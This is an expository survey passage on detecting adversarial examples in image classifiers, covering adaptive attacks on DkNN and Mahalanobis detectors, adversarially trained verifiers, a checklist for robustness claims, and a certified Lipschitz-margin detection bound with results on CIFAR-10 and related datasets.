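Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an attacker who knew about it, and the attacker mostly failed. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the detector with the same settings and compared the original attack with a stronger one. Both attacks could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.2 of its range, about six times the usual limit of 8/255 for photographs. DkNN's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 88.9% under the original attack and 17.4% under the stronger one.

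The credibility score did not make up for this. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%, and 28% of the adversarial images still passed. When the perturbation limit was 0.3 instead of 0.2, 43% passed. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, and one that was would probably get more images through.

*AdvKnn* (2019) also found that credibility did not detect its attacks effectively. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin, 2020) then presented a better attack, which needed smaller changes to the input than the 2019 attack to fool every model tested.

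### When a test attack fails for the wrong reason

The detector was the same in both tests, so the gap between 88.9% and 17.4% came entirely from the quality of the attack. Neighbour votes make it easy to test a detector with too weak an attack. Suppose $k = 4$ and an image labelled "bus" has one bus among its neighbours, so its score is 0.25. Almost any tiny change to the image leaves it with the same four neighbours, so the score stays at 0.25 and its gradient is zero. A slightly larger change might replace a panda with a bus and raise the score to 0.5, but the gradient can't be used to find that change. An attack that relies on the gradient can therefore get stuck even when a fooling image is nearby.

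Hashing and rounding add more jumps of this kind. A Mahalanobis distance changes smoothly almost everywhere, so a failed attack on it is better evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a vote.

Besides flat scores, a badly scaled objective can make an informed attack fail. One detector in the 2017 study ran the network many times with random units switched off and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first informed attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scaling of the attack's objective, and their revised attack succeeded 98% of the time.

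Raising $\varepsilon$, the limit on how much an attacker can change an image, can reveal a flawed test. With no limit, the attacker can submit an ordinary photograph of the wrong class, which the detector should accept. Detection should therefore fail as $\varepsilon$ grows, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed. DkNN's accuracy fell to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ under the stronger attack, but it fell much more slowly under the original test.

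### Mahalanobis detection falls from 100% to 0%

In July 2026, Borji tested several distance detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, setting each threshold for about 5% false positives on held-out clean images. The table gives the share of inputs flagged:

| Detector | Clean images | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 4% | 100% | 0% |
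| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 4% | 95% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, earlier layer | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine similarity | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The informed attacker did not need the detector's exact parameters. Inputs made to evade one Mahalanobis detector also evaded another that Borji fitted to different data.

However, these images differed from ordinary adversarial examples. The $L_2$ change was about 12, roughly seven times the maximum that a limit of 8/255 allows for pictures of this size. The network also still labelled the images correctly, while five volunteers could recognise only 9% of them. The test shows that an attacker can control the Mahalanobis score, but not that a small change can do this and also produce a wrong label.

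*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) filled most of that gap in November. It used ordinary attacks with a limit of 8/255 and a Mahalanobis score that uses each feature's variance but ignores correlations between features. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the score caught none of the informed attacks on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on SVHN and 0.2% on STL-10. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so attacked images were nearly always scored as more typical than clean ones. A full covariance matrix might do better, though Borji's results give little reason to expect it.

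### Detectors that kept part of their accuracy

MeetSafe and FADER both kept part of their accuracy in adaptive tests. These results are some evidence of robustness, but the designers chose the attacks themselves, as Papernot and McDaniel did for DkNN.

*Learning to Verify* trains the detector on adaptive attacks. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to predict the true class of images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier to classify. In use, the detector flags an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class that the classifier chose. This requires one extra forward pass and no stored training images.

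The method also uses activation signatures during training. A class's signature is a set of up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. The training attacks try to match the signature of the wrong class, so the verifier is trained on adversarial images whose activations resemble those of genuine members of that class.

The table shows the share of informed attacks that the verifier caught at a 5% false-positive rate:

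| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 39% | 42% | 47% |
| AutoAttack with refinement, same limit | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| CW, $L_2$ limit 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62% |

The AutoAttack results are encouraging because the verifier was trained only on PGD. Still, most of the $L_\infty$ attacks evaded detection, as did nearly all the CW attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

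The size of the change may explain why STL-10 is different. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ change of 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 pictures normally have nine times as many values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ change of 5.2, well above the limit.

Training against informed attacks improved detection, but the signatures did not. Removing the signatures raised the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832, although it made the verifier less accurate on clean images. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adversarial training instead, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in a single-run comparison.

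### Whether compression helps the attacker

A detector that compresses the training data gives an attacker fewer conditions to satisfy. If it checks only the distances to ten pivots, the attacker can still move a representation in hundreds of directions without changing those distances. If it fits a single Gaussian to several clusters, it can accept points in the empty space between them. Compressed scores also tend to be smoother and easier to reconstruct, since the mean of a class hardly changes when the attacker computes it from different photographs.

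A full search accepts inputs near any suitable group of stored examples, including odd or mislabelled ones, and compression can remove this weakness. If a few bus photographs have representations close to those of pandas, an attacker can get a panda image accepted as a "bus" with a smaller change, at least when $k$ is small. Comparing inputs with class means instead would mostly remove the influence of those photographs. The detector's robustness depends on how much of the space near clean images it accepts under a wrong label, and this doesn't necessarily grow when fewer points are stored.

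Few measurements are available. Under FADER's stronger attack, compression hardly affected the single-layer detector but weakened the multi-layer one on two of three datasets. Carlini and Wagner evaded the full kernel-density detector on MNIST using only 100 of its training images. When they gave the attacker 5% of the data and the defender the other 95%, evasion required no larger changes to the images than before. A large reference set therefore added little protection against an attacker with a small sample of the data.

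Borji's attacker, who did not know about the detector, produced inputs that the Gaussian summaries caught and the neighbour search missed. The search missed them because their representations still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. Nobody seems to have attacked a full DkNN and a compressed version of it with equal effort, so the effect of compression on that detector is unknown.

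### Judging a robustness claim

Several of these checks come from the recommendations of Carlini and Wagner, and the others follow from the failures above. A claim is more credible if the testers

- designed an attack for this detector and classifier together, and a separate one for each competing or compressed version,
- used strong attacks with many steps, not only FGSM,
- checked that the attack had usable gradients and that detection collapsed as they raised the budget,
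- set the threshold on clean images that they had not used to fit the detector,
- reported true-positive and false-positive rates together, including the true-positive rate at 1% false positives,
- ran the attack on the classifier alone, to show how much the detector adds,
- tried more than one measure of change and at least one dataset harder than MNIST, and
- released their code, so that others can attack the detector too.

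In Borji's test, the detector with one covariance per class flagged every informed attack when its threshold was set on the images used for fitting, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images. The threshold check would have prevented the serious mistake of taking this detector to be robust.

Testers should also report what fraction of attacks defeat the whole system. If 60% of attempts change the label and the detector catches 90% of those, 6% of all attempts succeed. A reader given only the 90% figure could not tell how much of the protection comes from the classifier.

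### Certified detection

Even a test that passes every check covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every attack within a set budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) gives such a proof for networks whose outputs change at a bounded rate.

Let $g(x)$ be the list of class scores that the network gives to $x$. The network is $L$-Lipschitz if

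$$\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

for every pair of inputs. The margin $q(x)$ is the highest class score minus the second highest, so it is close to zero near a decision boundary.

Suppose the network assigns a clean image $x$ to class $y$, and an attack within the $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ produces an image $x'$ that it assigns to class $j$. The winning class leads every other class by at least the margin, so

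$$q(x) \le g_y(x) - g_j(x), \qquad q(x') \le g_j(x') - g_y(x').$$

Let $a = g_j(x') - g_j(x)$ and $b = g_y(x') - g_y(x)$ be the changes in the two scores. Adding the inequalities gives

$$q(x) + q(x') \le a - b \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $(a-b)^2$ is never more than $2(a^2+b^2)$. The last holds because $a$ and $b$ are two entries of the change in $g$, whose total length is at most $L\varepsilon$. Therefore

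$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The detector has no access to $q(x)$, but a margin is never negative, so it can use the simpler bound on the right. If it rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, it catches every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker made it.

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the detector rejects margins up to 0.42. A clean image with a margin of 0.9 passes, and no attack within the budget can change its label, because that would require a negative margin. The detector also rejects a clean image with a margin of 0.3.

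Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have $L = 1$:

| $L_2$ budget | Successful attacks caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

These budgets are small. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each pixel value by less than half a brightness step, yet at that budget the detector already rejects one clean image in ten. At a budget of 1.0 it rejects almost everything. However, the rule uses only the class scores and $L$, so it needs no reference set and almost no extra computation.

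The paper also reports that an existing rule, which rejects images whose certified radius is below $\varepsilon$, wrongly rejected 22% of clean images at a budget of 0.1. According to the paper's formulas, this rule and the new one should reject the same images. The difference could come from a larger constant in the radius calculation, so it is weak evidence that the new rule is better.

Most networks have no known value of $L$ small enough to be useful. For these, Zhang and colleagues estimate the rate of change around each input. On an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, their two detectors caught every BIM attack in the main tests, but also rejected about 30% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. With adversarial training, one detector's false-positive rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught over 99% of PGD attacks.

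With an estimated rate, the proof covers an attacked image only if the estimate is high enough for that image. It covered 62 to 83% of the BIM attacks on CIFAR-10. An informed attacker still failed to get any image past the detectors, but the share covered fell to between 3% and 31%. A slower, more cautious estimate raised that share to at least 67%, but increased false positives by up to 7 points in the main tests. On ImageNet, up to 13% of the informed attacker's successful adversarial images got past the weaker detector when it used the basic estimate. An operator can't check whether the proof covers a particular suspicious input, because the condition depends on the unaltered original.
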